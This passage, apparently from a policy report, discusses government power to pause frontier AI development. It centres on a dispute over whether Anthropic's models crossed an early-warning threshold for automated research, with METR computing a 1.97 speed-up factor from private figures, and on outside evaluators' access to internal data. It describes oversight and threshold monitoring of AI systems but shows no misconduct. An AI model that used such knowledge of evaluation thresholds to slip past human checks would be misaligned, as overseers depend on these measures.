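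A power to pause depends on knowing when a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic and its evaluators have already struggled to agree on that. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

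Officials would need the private figures to make that judgement. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations regular access to its internal data, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A government could ask for the same access through information rights.
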